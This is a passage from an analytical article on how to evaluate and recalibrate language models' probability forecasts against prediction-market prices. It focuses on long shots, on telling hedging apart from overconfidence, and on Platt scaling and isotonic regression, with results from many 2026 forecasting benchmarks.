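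*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on these market questions. ForecastBench's index gives 50 points for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect forecasts. Submitting the price from the prompt unchanged would score 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than that. The benchmark's own baseline models answered the same questions under both conditions, typically scoring 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had repeated it.

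Dominus also tested 527 entries individually, and 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate. These tests used the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters were shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). The comparison with 70.9 is fairer to forecasters who had only the older price.

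A forecast can resemble the market price without being copied from it. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market, but about half of the questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any two competent forecasters would agree on most of those. A more direct test is to change the price in the prompt and keep everything else the same. If the forecast rises from 4% to 8% when the price is changed from 4 cents to 8 cents, the model is relying on the price.

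Some systems that are given the market price forecast better than the price alone. On ForecastBench's market questions, *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.075 for its own system, which had access to the price, and 0.096 for the price alone. The best earlier model was also given the price but scored worse, at 0.109. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which covers bets on the words companies will use in earnings calls, found that combining the market's probability with a model's forecast improved predictions.

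To measure how well a model forecasts by itself, the evaluator has to withhold the market price. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) withheld both prices and search results from models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. If a model can search, the evaluator also needs to block prediction-market sites.

The market price should also date from the same time as the model's latest information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore used the last price before each model's training cutoff instead of the closing price. When nobody had yet placed a bet, it used the market's starting probability, which is 50% unless the creator changes it. An evaluator testing long shots should drop questions with no bets before the cutoff, because a default of 50% isn't a forecast.

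### What a profit proves

Making money against the market might seem to settle whether a model's probabilities are better. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show why it doesn't. Their betting rule makes the size of a bet depend on how far the forecast *p* is from the price *q*. For a yes/no contract and the Brier score, the rule is to buy 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, or bet against the event if that number is negative. With an outcome *y* of 1 or 0, the profit before costs is

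2(*p* − *q*)(*y* − *q*) = [(*q* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²] + (*p* − *q*)²

The part in square brackets is how much the forecast beats the price on the Brier score. The last term measures the gap between the forecast and the price and can't be negative, so a model can profit even when it scores worse than the market.

Suppose a contract costs 5 cents, the true chance is 3% and the model says 0.1%. The model's probability is thirty times too low, and its expected Brier score is 0.00044 worse than the price's. But the last term adds 0.00240, so the expected profit is 0.00196. A model that answered 0% to every question would also profit from such contracts. The profit shows that the prices were too high, but not that the model's probabilities were calibrated or that it could tell one long shot from another. Discrimination can be tested by comparing the model's profit with the profit from betting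 the same amount against every contract at similar prices.

Gu and colleagues found this in real forecasts when they simulated bets for 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events. With one prompt, GPT-5.5 made a 16.8% profit on the money staked. Being less accurate than the market lowered its return by 15.4 percentage points, but disagreeing with the market added 32.2. Claude Fable 5 made a 29.0% profit, of which 12.3 points came from being more accurate than the market.

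Accurate forecasts can also lose money. If a forecast for a yes/no contract is closer to the true chance than the price is, the bet it favors has a positive expected profit before fees, but fees can exceed that profit. With three or more outcomes, whether a more accurate forecaster makes money also depends on the betting rule. Gu and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster is more accurate than the market on the Brier score but loses money by following the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets.

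A short record of profit is especially weak evidence of an edge when prices are extreme. Someone with no edge who bets against 50 independent 1-cent contracts, each with a true chance of 1%, will win every bet 61% of the time. In a live test by Gu and colleagues, a Gemini 3 agent turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, an 80% return. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

### Treating the price as a second forecaster

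Resolved outcomes should be the standard, with the market judged by the same tests as the model:

1. Record the prices for buying and selling at the moment of the forecast, and use the midpoint. Set aside contracts where the gap between them is large relative to the price.
2. Get the model's forecast without the price. If the model will have the price in actual use, collect a second forecast with it.
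3. Score the model and the price against the outcomes of the same questions. Calculate REL, RES, the log score and the ratio of actual to expected events for both.
4. Group related contracts by event when calculating error bars, and check whether the result changes when each event counts equally.
5. Recalibrate both on one set of questions and compare them on another. Fit the market's correction separately by topic and time to settlement if there are enough events.
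6. Fit a regression of outcomes on the log-odds of both forecasts. If adding the model's forecast improves predictions on new questions, the model knows something that the price doesn't reflect.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* shows why the decomposition is worth applying to the market. Kalshi's political prices had a REL of 0.024, while no other category exceeded 0.001. They also had the highest RES, at 0.147. Here is how they would compare with an imaginary model that is almost perfectly calibrated but has less information about the same questions:

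| | Political prices on Kalshi | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| RES | 0.147 | 0.120 |
| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.123 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.095 | 0.122 |

The raw Brier scores are nearly equal, but as with Model C, recalibration brings out the market's better discrimination.

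## What tests of language models show at the extremes

Most published forecasting tests report one score for all their questions, or a calibration error averaged over all probabilities. Their evidence about long shots comes from side results, such as the lowest bin of a calibration plot or a breakdown by market price. Some of these results look like hedging and others like overconfidence. Much of this disagreement may come from how the evaluators grouped the forecasts.

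### When the prompt contains the market price

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before October 11, 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sports. Every model received the same news reports and the latest market prices. The best models scored about as well as those prices, with a Brier score of 0.184 for GPT-5 and 0.187 for the market.

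Yang and colleagues compared the best- and worst-calibrated models. The two were similar in the middle of the probability range, but the best one, OpenAI's o3, did much better below 10% and above 90%, where its forecasts almost always pointed to the right outcome. They think this helps explain the gap in Brier scores, because models often gave such extreme probabilities. The result suggests that the worst model was overconfident, since more of the events it had nearly ruled out happened. It shows less about o3's calibration, because if almost none of the events given probabilities of 0 to 10% happen, those forecasts could be accurate ones of 1% or badly inflated ones of 8%.

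The low bins also hold less evidence than their size suggests. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes/no markets, an average of 53 each, because a question such as who will win the NBA championship has one market per team. A single result settles all the markets for that question, as with the 100 cardinals in a conclave.

In a subset of 100 events, Yang and colleagues found that most models were "more conservative" than the market. They looked only at markets that resolved "yes", and the models' probabilities for these were mostly below the price. Hedging would produce that pattern for favourites, but so would subtracting a few points from every price, which would make long-shot forecasts too low. We can't tell which explanation is right without the markets that resolved "no", which would include about 970 of every 1,000 markets correctly priced at 3%.

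A forecast can also be less extreme than the market price without being a hedge, because the price itself may be too extreme. All five models that the paper highlights had a lower calibration error than the market (0.041 to 0.067, against 0.069). Calibration error here is the average absolute gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

Seeing the market price probably accounts for much of that good calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a small open model to forecast, reports that the model's calibration error before training was 0.099 with the market price, 0.170 with neither the price nor search, and 0.185 with evidence it had searched for. Prophet Arena therefore shows how well models use a price, which may differ from how well they estimate a small probability without one.

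### Markets that are almost certain

In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets without showing the models the market price. They ran the tests at five points between each market's opening and its close, with and without web search. The table shows the models' Brier scores with search divided by the market's, so a figure above 1 means the model did worse than the market.

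| Market price | Forecasts per model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 254 | 1.69 | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| 10–30% or 70–90% | 267 | 1.19 | 1.43 | 1.86 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 100 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 40–60% | 129 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.12 |

All ten models did worst relative to the market when the market was nearly certain. The ratios of their Brier scores to the market's exaggerate the effect because the market's own score is small there. If prices of 5% were exactly right, the market's score would average 0.0475 and that of a model with Claude's ratio would average 0.080, a difference of 0.033. By the same reasoning, Claude's advantage on even contests would be about 0.075.

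Lee and colleagues don't report whether the models' probabilities were too high or too low, but the Brier score ratios rule out some possibilities. Suppose a model were always at least as extreme as the market, giving 5% or less whenever the price was 5%. Its worst possible score on a forecast would be 1, for giving 0% to an event that happened. A market price of 10% or less would score at least 0.81 on the same event, and its score would be at least as high as the model's whenever the event didn't happen. The model's overall Brier score could therefore be at most 1/0.81, or 1.23, times the market's. Even Claude's was 1.69 times the market's, so every model must have given many probabilities that were less extreme than the price or on the opposite side of 50%.

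Another of the paper's results supports this. In 81 of the 254 cases, Claude's probability was more than 20 points from the price. Prices this extreme leave room for a gap that large only towards the middle or beyond it. Claude was right against the market in 19.8% of those cases, or about 16, which on a yes/no question means that the outcome the market thought unlikely occurred. The market had given those outcomes less than a 10% chance, so Claude's probabilities seem to have reflected something that the prices didn't. But they were much too far from the prices, and Claude's Brier score on these cases was 1.72 times the market's. That looks like real discrimination with poor calibration, but the evidence is thin. Each market appears up to five times, so the 16 cases could come from as few as four markets, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

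### How well models tell questions apart

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* gave six Claude and Qwen models only the text of its 3,000 Polymarket questions, and split Claude Opus's Brier score with Murphy's formula. The paper doesn't specify the version of Opus, but the model's score after the cutoff is closest to that of Opus 4.6.

| | Questions resolved by the end of 2024 | Questions resolved from June 30, 2025 |
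|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| RES | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| UNC | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus discriminated better but was less well calibrated on the older questions, which its training data could have covered. Partial recall of outcomes from training could explain both differences, because it could lead the model to give extreme probabilities that are often right but sometimes badly wrong. The differences may also be due to chance, since the 95% intervals for the two periods overlap for both calibration (REL) and discrimination (RES).

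On the newer questions, perfect recalibration would improve the score by 0.012. The forecasts' resolution is 16% of the uncertainty term, so most of the remaining error comes from poor separation between events that happened and events that didn't. Some of that error may be unavoidable, but the study has no market prices or human forecasts that would help show how much.

We can learn almost nothing about long shots from these figures. Suppose Opus gave a probability of 5% on a tenth of the questions and only 1% of those events happened. That fivefold error would add 0.1 × 0.04² = 0.00016 to REL, about 1% of the total. The UNC values imply that roughly a third of the events happened, so the score mostly reflects larger probabilities.

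The cutoff date is also wrong for some models. The study treats every question resolved on or after June 30, 2025 as new to all of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026, and about 480 of its 1,152 "new" questions had resolved by then. The problem is minor for Opus 4.6, affecting 51 of 1,501 questions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters in a series of tournaments. In the last quarter of 2024, 44 bots competed, and ten professionals answered some of the same questions. Metaculus compared the professionals' median forecast with that of the best bot, pgodzinai, which combined runs of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both appeared well calibrated, but the professionals discriminated better. Their probabilities averaged 44 points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, compared with 26 points for the bot.

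For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, this difference equals RES divided by UNC. If the professionals and the bot were both nearly perfectly calibrated, the professionals removed about 44% of the uncertainty and the bot about 26%.

The professionals also gave lower probabilities to the events they thought least likely. The lowest fifth of their forecasts averaged 2%, compared with 7% for the bot. Both can be calibrated, because a forecaster who knows less should give less extreme probabilities. But a fifth of the questions is only about 20, which is too few to confirm that either was calibrated at that level. If 20 independent events each had a 7% chance of happening, there would be a 23% chance that none of them happened.

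The bot gave Nvidia a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, apparently because it put the company's value at $1.2 trillion when it was actually $3.6 trillion. The professionals gave it a 72% chance. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the question became one of the bot's best results despite the error.

By 2026 the gap in total score had nearly closed. Metaculus multiplies the difference in log score by 100, so a negative number means that the bots did worse:

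| Tournament | Bots against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If the professionals correctly gave long shots a 10% chance, a bot that randomly gave 1.9% or 27% would score −8.9 on average. A bot that always gave 15% would average about −1.1, close to the 2026 result.

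In the 2026 tournament, a team of top bots faced ten professionals on 99 questions. The team scored −2.5 on the 63 yes/no questions, compared with −14.8 on such questions in the second quarter of 2025. Individual bots were further behind, and nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, according to Metaculus. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that a bot finished third, behind two people, in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with a larger field.

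Total scores don't show whether the bots caught up by improving their discrimination or their calibration. The best bot was already well calibrated in 2024, so discrimination is the more likely explanation, but both the bots and the questions have changed since then. The scores also don't show whether bots now give justified probabilities of 2% as often as the professionals did.

### A lean towards "no"

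In an early study, *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from a prediction market for Google employees. The model rated most events as unlikely. On 78 events open on August 1, 2022, its Brier score was 0.122 and the market's was 0.133. None of the more elaborate strategies they tried, such as looking for base rates or breaking an event into steps, beat a simple prompt.

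Pratt and colleagues suspected that the simple prompt did well only because PaLM 2 tended to give low numbers and most of the events didn't happen. To check, they reversed the wording of each question. PaLM 2 gave the events an average chance of 25% and the reversed events 60%. These should have added up to 100% but came to about 86%, so PaLM 2 was giving too low a probability to whichever outcome the question named.

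The published scores imply that about a quarter of the events happened. PaLM 2's average of 25% was therefore almost exactly right, and the employees' average of 33% was too high. PaLM 2's tendency to give low probabilities happened to suit these questions, but it would have hurt the model's score on a set where most events occurred.

Pratt and colleagues also averaged the Brier scores for events that happened and events that didn't, giving each group equal weight. The employees did better on that measure, scoring 0.175 against 0.196. But only a quarter of the events happened, so the measure counts each of them about three times as heavily as each event that didn't. That extra weight rewards higher probabilities, so the result isn't good evidence that the employees knew more.

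The bias has since reversed in most models, at least for events of middling probability. Cho and Koshiyama tested 16 models, and 14 gave probabilities of success and failure that added up to more than 100%.

Some newer models still assign too low a probability to "yes" on particular topics. In the study of cancer trials, Fezzi found that every model underestimated the share that would run to completion. Average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, but 75% of the trials were completed. The sample contained no unlikely events, so the low forecasts could reflect either hedging towards 50% or a lean towards "no".

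### Runaway growth

Merrill, Lee and Karger (*Is Capability a Liability?*, 2026) tested forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them, such as cases in an epidemic. They asked up to 30 models for five percentiles of the future value, from the 10th to the 90th. The 90th percentile is the level the outcome should have a 10% chance of exceeding. They scored the forecasts with the CRPS and compared the scores with each model's general capability, measured by a composite of other benchmarks.

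In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better, and a negative one that they forecast worse.

| Forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemic that grows exponentially, then declines | −0.62 |
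| Simulated series that grows steadily, then drops | +0.61 |
| US house prices, 36 months ahead from December 2005 | −0.67 |

More capable models were better at spotting exponential growth and expected more of it, which raised the 90th percentile of their forecasts but hardly changed the 10th. When growth stopped, the 90th percentile was far above the actual value. The steady-growth series also ended in a drop, but extending a straight line too far causes a much smaller error.

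In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s. Its reasoning included the possibility that currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but its forecast followed the trend, and the median was about seven million times too high.

If the 90th percentile is too high, the model gives too much probability to extreme values. If asked whether measles cases would pass a very high level, it might give a probability of 10% when the true chance was 1%, which looks like hedging on a long shot. If its whole forecast is too high, as in the Brazilian case, it also gives too little probability to an early end to the growth, which looks like overconfidence. A single mistake about growth can look like either hedging or overconfidence, depending on which question the evaluator asks.

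Ordinary yes/no questions did not reveal the problem. When Merrill and colleagues asked about the same strategy games in yes/no form, such as whether a civilization's treasury would grow, more capable models got better Brier scores (a correlation of +0.45), the reverse of the CRPS result. The same reversal appeared when they derived yes/no forecasts from the models' own percentiles. The CRPS revealed the problem because it covers every level the outcome could reach, including the very high ones where the errors were.

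The house-price, hyperinflation and COVID-19 series were chosen because the growth was known to have ended, so those results don't show how often models make this mistake. The measles data are better evidence, since they cover 1,339 outbreaks by state and season, including mild ones. But the CRPS is measured in cases, so a few very large misses can dominate a model's average. A count of how often outcomes exceeded the 90th percentile would show whether models gave extreme values too much probability in general. Since the percentiles stop at the 90th, the study can't show how models estimate chances of 1%.

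### Models released since mid-2026

None of the tests described here that include models from the second half of 2026 reports results for ordinary long shots separately.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. They tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and five open models on 287 questions. The models could use only information from before July 1, 2026. With search, the five best models had Brier scores of about 0.18. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the best three did slightly better than the market, whose prices they couldn't see.

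Their calibration error averages over ten equal-width bins, so it can't isolate the tail. At this sample size, chance alone would also give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 0.06 if its forecasts were spread evenly over the bins.

Tao and colleagues tested recent models on questions collected in September 2026, and every model did worse than the market. But their benchmark excluded long shots, so it doesn't measure how well the models predict them.

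Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial forecasting systems for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centers. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. For US respiratory infections halving by 2040, they gave 7% and 8.8%. Both gaps are under two percentage points, but one treaty estimate is more than twice the other. Neither question has resolved.

### Hedging, overconfidence or neither

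Sorting the results by direction shows a pattern in how the evaluators grouped the forecasts:

| Test | Grouped by | Apparent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models on nearly certain markets (Lee and colleagues) | Market price | Hedging |
| Most models on Prophet Arena (Yang and colleagues) | Market price, "yes" outcomes only | Hedging |
| Team of top bots, third quarter of 2024 (Metaculus) | Stated probability | Hedging |
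| Claude Opus 4.5 on KalshiBench (Nel) | Stated probability | Overconfidence |
| Claude Sonnet 5 on uncertain markets (Tao and colleagues) | Stated probability | Overconfidence |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on cancer trials (Fezzi) | Stated probability | Overconfidence |
| Best bot, fourth quarter of 2024 (Metaculus) | Stated probability | Neither |

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged seven models' probabilities for football matches and also found no consistent bias, although biases in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average.

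Claude Opus 4.5 appears to hedge in one test and to be overconfident in another, though both used Kalshi questions from around the end of 2025. Noise could produce both results, because noisy forecasts tend to look too cautious when grouped by market price and too extreme when grouped by stated probability. Lee and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check this by regrouping the forecasts by stated probability. If events that Claude put at 5% happened more than 5% of the time in that data too, the two tests would agree.

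Averaging may explain some of the remaining differences. The overconfident results come from single answers, while the Metaculus team that looked underconfident combined the forecasts of several bots. AIA Forecaster, which also combines several forecasts, reportedly hedged too. Averaging can reveal hedging that was hidden by noise in the individual forecasts. But the best bot of late 2024 looked calibrated even though it also averaged its runs, after dropping the two most extreme of eight.

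Repeated runs of one model often differ too little for averaging to change the result much. In Fezzi's study, the typical standard deviation between runs was about two percentage points. DeepSeek was the exception, with answers that jumped between 0 and 100 from one run to another on 21% of a subset of trials. Averaging those answers would give moderate probabilities and remove much of the apparent certainty.

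Search improves accuracy, but its effect on the direction of the error is unclear. All ten models in Lee and colleagues' study trailed the market by much less with search than without it in the last of the five forecasts for each market, when prices are often close to 0 or 100%. A model that hasn't seen the latest news has good reason to avoid extreme probabilities. However, some of the gain may come from leakage, because the searches relied on date filters. Wang and colleagues found that models that read more pages gained more from search, and Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question. Tao and colleagues found that changing the search provider could shift a model's Brier score by 0.043, more than the difference between the models they tested.

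Longer reasoning is another possible cause of overconfidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats a finding that reasoning worsens it on prediction-market questions. The description matches KalshiBench's conclusion, which is unreliable because several models seem to have reported confidence in their own answers instead of the chance of the event.

The wording of the prompt can move probabilities in either direction. PaLM 2 gave consistently higher probabilities when it had to write a rationale first. The prompt for the best bot of late 2024 included the statements that the model had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve "yes", which could help explain why the bot's lowest forecasts averaged 7%. Metaculus's own bots are prompted to put extra weight on the status quo, which should lower their probabilities for most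 long shots.

Telling models what the data describe sometimes has a large effect. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date for COVID-19 data, the correlation between capability and accuracy rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Yang and colleagues found that calibration stayed stable when they varied the prompt, but their models could see the market price.

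None of these studies varied search, averaging and wording on the same set of long shots. Doing so for a single model would show which of them changes the direction of its errors.

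## Correcting the probabilities and training for better ones

An evaluator who has measured the direction of a model's errors can correct for them without knowing the cause. The evaluator can recalibrate the probabilities or, with more resources, train the model on resolved questions, which can also change how well it tells likely events from unlikely ones.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

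Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, uses the same straight line in log-odds that served earlier as a test for hedging:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × stated log-odds

The evaluator picks the shift *a* and the slope *b* that give the best log score on resolved questions. Model C, for example, gave 20% to events that happened 11% of the time and 5% to events that happened 1% of the time. Fitting the line takes three steps:

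1. Convert everything to log-odds. The stated probabilities become −1.386 and −2.944, and the observed rates become −2.091 and −4.595.
2. Divide the gap between the observed values by the gap between the stated ones. The slope is 2.504/1.558, or about 1.61.
3. Find the shift that makes the line pass through both points. It is −2.091 + 1.607 × 1.386, or about 0.14.

The line turns 20% into 11% and 5% into 1%. It fits perfectly only because it has two parameters and Model C's forecasts took only two values. It would turn 1% into 0.07%, but none of Model C's forecasts was 1%, so no outcomes support that figure.

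Isotonic regression corrects the probabilities using CORP's rising step curve. It can fit a curved pattern that a straight line would miss, but it assigns 0% to the lowest group of forecasts if none of the events in that group happened. For a group of 300 questions, adding 0.5 to the event count and 1 to the question count would give 0.17% instead.

The choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression hardly matters when there is plenty of data. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) recalibrated forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions, and got a Brier score of 0.0756 with isotonic regression and 0.0757 with Platt scaling. Platt scaling, which fits a straight line, can be safer with little data. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates whether language models' answers are right, fitted both on about 100 examples from a new subject.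 Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050, and isotonic regression to 0.080.

Some papers use "Platt scaling" to mean fitting a line to the probability itself instead of its log-odds. That version is a poor choice for long shots. With a slope of 5, for instance, the corrected probability for a forecast of 1% would be less than 1.05 times the one for a forecast of 0.1%, although the original forecasts differ tenfold.

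### Why the ranking stays the same

Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function keeps the forecasts in the same order and preserves ties, so AUC does not change. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever its slope is positive. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) notes that no recalibration can recover lost information.

Isotonic regression can change AUC slightly because it creates ties. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, merging the 2% and 3% groups raises AUC from 0.61 to 0.64, but only on the questions used for the fit.

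In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) fitted Platt scaling (on the raw probability) and isotonic regression to 1,917 forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then applied them to 1,614 later ones. Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score improved from 0.146 to 0.129 with either method. Its AUC stayed at 0.723 after Platt scaling and rose to 0.724 after isotonic regression.

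### A slope that helped one system and hurt another

*AIA Forecaster* claims that language models hedge towards 50%, and suggests that the likely cause is the training that turns them into assistants. In one of its two examples, both from OpenAI's o3, the model gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index did rise, but o3 had cited a historical rate of about 61%, so its forecast isn't evidence of hedging.

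The second example is more convincing. When asked whether a swimming world record would survive another month, o3 reasoned that a 14-year-old record had a better than 99% chance of lasting any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against unknowns. Even so, the month included the Paris Olympics, when records are more likely to fall.

The statistical evidence is stronger. The system averaged the probabilities from ten runs on each of 498 ForecastBench questions, then multiplied the log-odds of the average by √3, or about 1.73, without adding a constant. That multiplier came from earlier theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts, so nobody had tuned it to these questions.

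| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Fixed slope of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the other 497 questions | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on an older benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on the other 497 questions | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on an older benchmark | 0.1134 |

These results are weak evidence about long shots. The largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. A slope of √3 moves a 30% forecast to 19%, which clearly affects the Brier score, but changes to forecasts close to zero hardly affect it.

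Assistant training may not be the main cause of the hedging either. When *AIA Forecaster* applied the same kind of correction to the median forecasts of human superforecasters, the best slope was 1.72. Both the human and machine forecasts were combinations, and combining forecasts can itself produce hedging, as we saw with averaged runs. The best slope for the full AIA system was higher, at 2.27, so combining may not explain all of the system's hedging.

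A year later, some of the same researchers tried the √3 correction again in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, this time on GPT-5.1 with web search. On 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, it raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also raised the squared mismatch between forecasts for an event and its complement by 61%. For example, if a model gives 60% to both, the correction turns each into 67%, so the total goes from 20 points too high to 34 points too high.

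The most likely reason for the different result is noise. The paper describes the corrected forecasts as an ensemble mean, but 0.1517 is the score of single runs, which need a lower slope than averages do. GPT-5.1's runs were also noisier, with a variance of about 0.011, versus 0.005 for the AIA system. Applying √3 to the ten-run average would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report this. It also doesn't test whether the rise in the Brier score was larger than chance would produce.

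Other systems need the opposite correction or none at all. Dai and colleagues found that the models they tested were overconfident, which a slope below 1 would correct. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), Kevin Murphy found no clear gain from Platt scaling for a forecasting agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The same slope in the tail

A slope of √3 roughly raises a small probability to the power 1.73, so the relative change is larger for smaller forecasts. The last column of the table below shows how rare the events must actually be for the correction to improve the expected log score.

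| Stated | After a slope of √3 | Helps only if the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.3% | 13% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

A model whose 5% forecasts come true 3% of the time is hedging, yet this correction would make its log score worse. It would hurt an overconfident model's score more. Claude Opus 4.5's lowest forecasts on KalshiBench averaged 5.4%, which was already too low, and the correction would have lowered that average to 0.7%.

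The Brier score can hide this damage. Suppose a model gives calibrated forecasts of 1% on 500 long shots, but on 500 other questions it gives 30% to events that happen 19% of the time. Correcting the 30% forecasts improves the average Brier score by about 0.006, while the harm to the 1% forecasts worsens it by only 0.00005. But the long-shot forecasts are now about a thirtieth of what they should be, and someone who used them to price insurance would lose a lot of money.

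### Fitting on past questions and testing on later ones

A correction should imitate how people will use it, which means learning from outcomes that are already known and applying the result to questions that are still open:

1. Fix the whole forecasting procedure first, including the model version, the prompt, the number of runs and the floor.
2. Fit only on questions that resolved before anyone made the test forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* does this for its own trained model, using training questions that resolved before March 2026, validation questions released from March 1 that resolved before May 10, and test questions released from May 10 onwards.
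3. Keep all forecasts about one event on the same side of the split. Kevin Murphy left out one forecast at a time, and warns that forecasts for other dates of the same question stayed in the fit, so the results may be too optimistic.
4. Use the validation questions to choose between no correction, a shift, a slope with a shift, and isotonic regression. Score the winner once on the test questions.
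5. Check the long shots separately, by comparing actual with expected events before and after the correction.

The questions used to fit a correction should also resemble the ones the model will face. Calibration got worse when Dai and colleagues applied corrections fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket questions to 3,208 Kalshi questions. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.148 with their version of Platt scaling and to 0.141 with isotonic regression.

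Fitting a separate correction for each source or topic can help, but it divides the data. Kevin Murphy tried a compromise with one slope for all nine ForecastBench sources and a separate shift for each, plus a penalty that kept the shifts small. The system tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Separate shifts can't fully repair that combination, because overconfidence calls for a lower slope and underconfidence for a higher one. (In the main version of the system, a statistical tool produced the DBnomics forecasts, so the underconfidence there may have nothing to do with the language model.)

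Tiwari and colleagues faced a similar problem when they combined language models' forecasts with those from markets and crowds. They fitted weights for each source and blended them with weights fitted to all the data, giving the source's own weights a share of *n*/(*n* + 50), where *n* is its number of resolved questions. They also did not recalibrate until 150 earlier forecasts had resolved. Both rules are based on the number of questions, which is reasonable for a mixed set but too generous for long shots, because 150 questions with a base rate of 2% contain about three events.

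### When there are too few events to correct the tail

For long shots, the number of events that happened limits what correction the data can support. The ranges below are 95% intervals that assume the events are independent, and the last column is a rough guide.

| Long shots that happened | True rate as a multiple of the observed rate | Reasonable correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 to 2.3 | None, unless the error is several-fold |
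| 10 | 0.5 to 1.8 | One shift for all long shots |
| 30 | 0.7 to 1.4 | A shift, and a slope if the sample includes favourites |
| 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Separate rates for a few groups |

If an evaluator had tested Model C on 1,000 questions instead of 10,000, about nine of the 900 events it put at 5% would have happened. The 95% interval for their true rate would run from 0.5% to 1.9%. The evaluator could tell that 5% was too high, but would know the right replacement only to within a factor of nearly four. The corresponding interval for the slope would run from about 1.0 to 2.2.

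A correction also needs a lower limit. Suppose the data support lowering 5% to 3%, but the sample has almost no forecasts near 0.1%. A line with no shift would lower 0.1% to 0.03% by extrapolation alone. Keeping the same ratio below the lowest well-tested forecast would give 0.06%, and leaving those forecasts unchanged is also defensible. Either way, the evaluator should report the probability below which there are too few forecasts to support the correction.

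### Training with five different scores

Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of score matters as a training reward. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved news questions, once with each of five proper scores: log, Brier, Beta(2,8), Beta(8,8) and spherical. Beta(8,8) concentrates around 50%, and the spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

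For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. The training method subtracted the average score of the eight from each answer's score and made the above-average answers more likely. A common version of this method also divides by the standard deviation of the eight scores. Turtel and colleagues left that step out because it interferes with the incentive to give honest probabilities.

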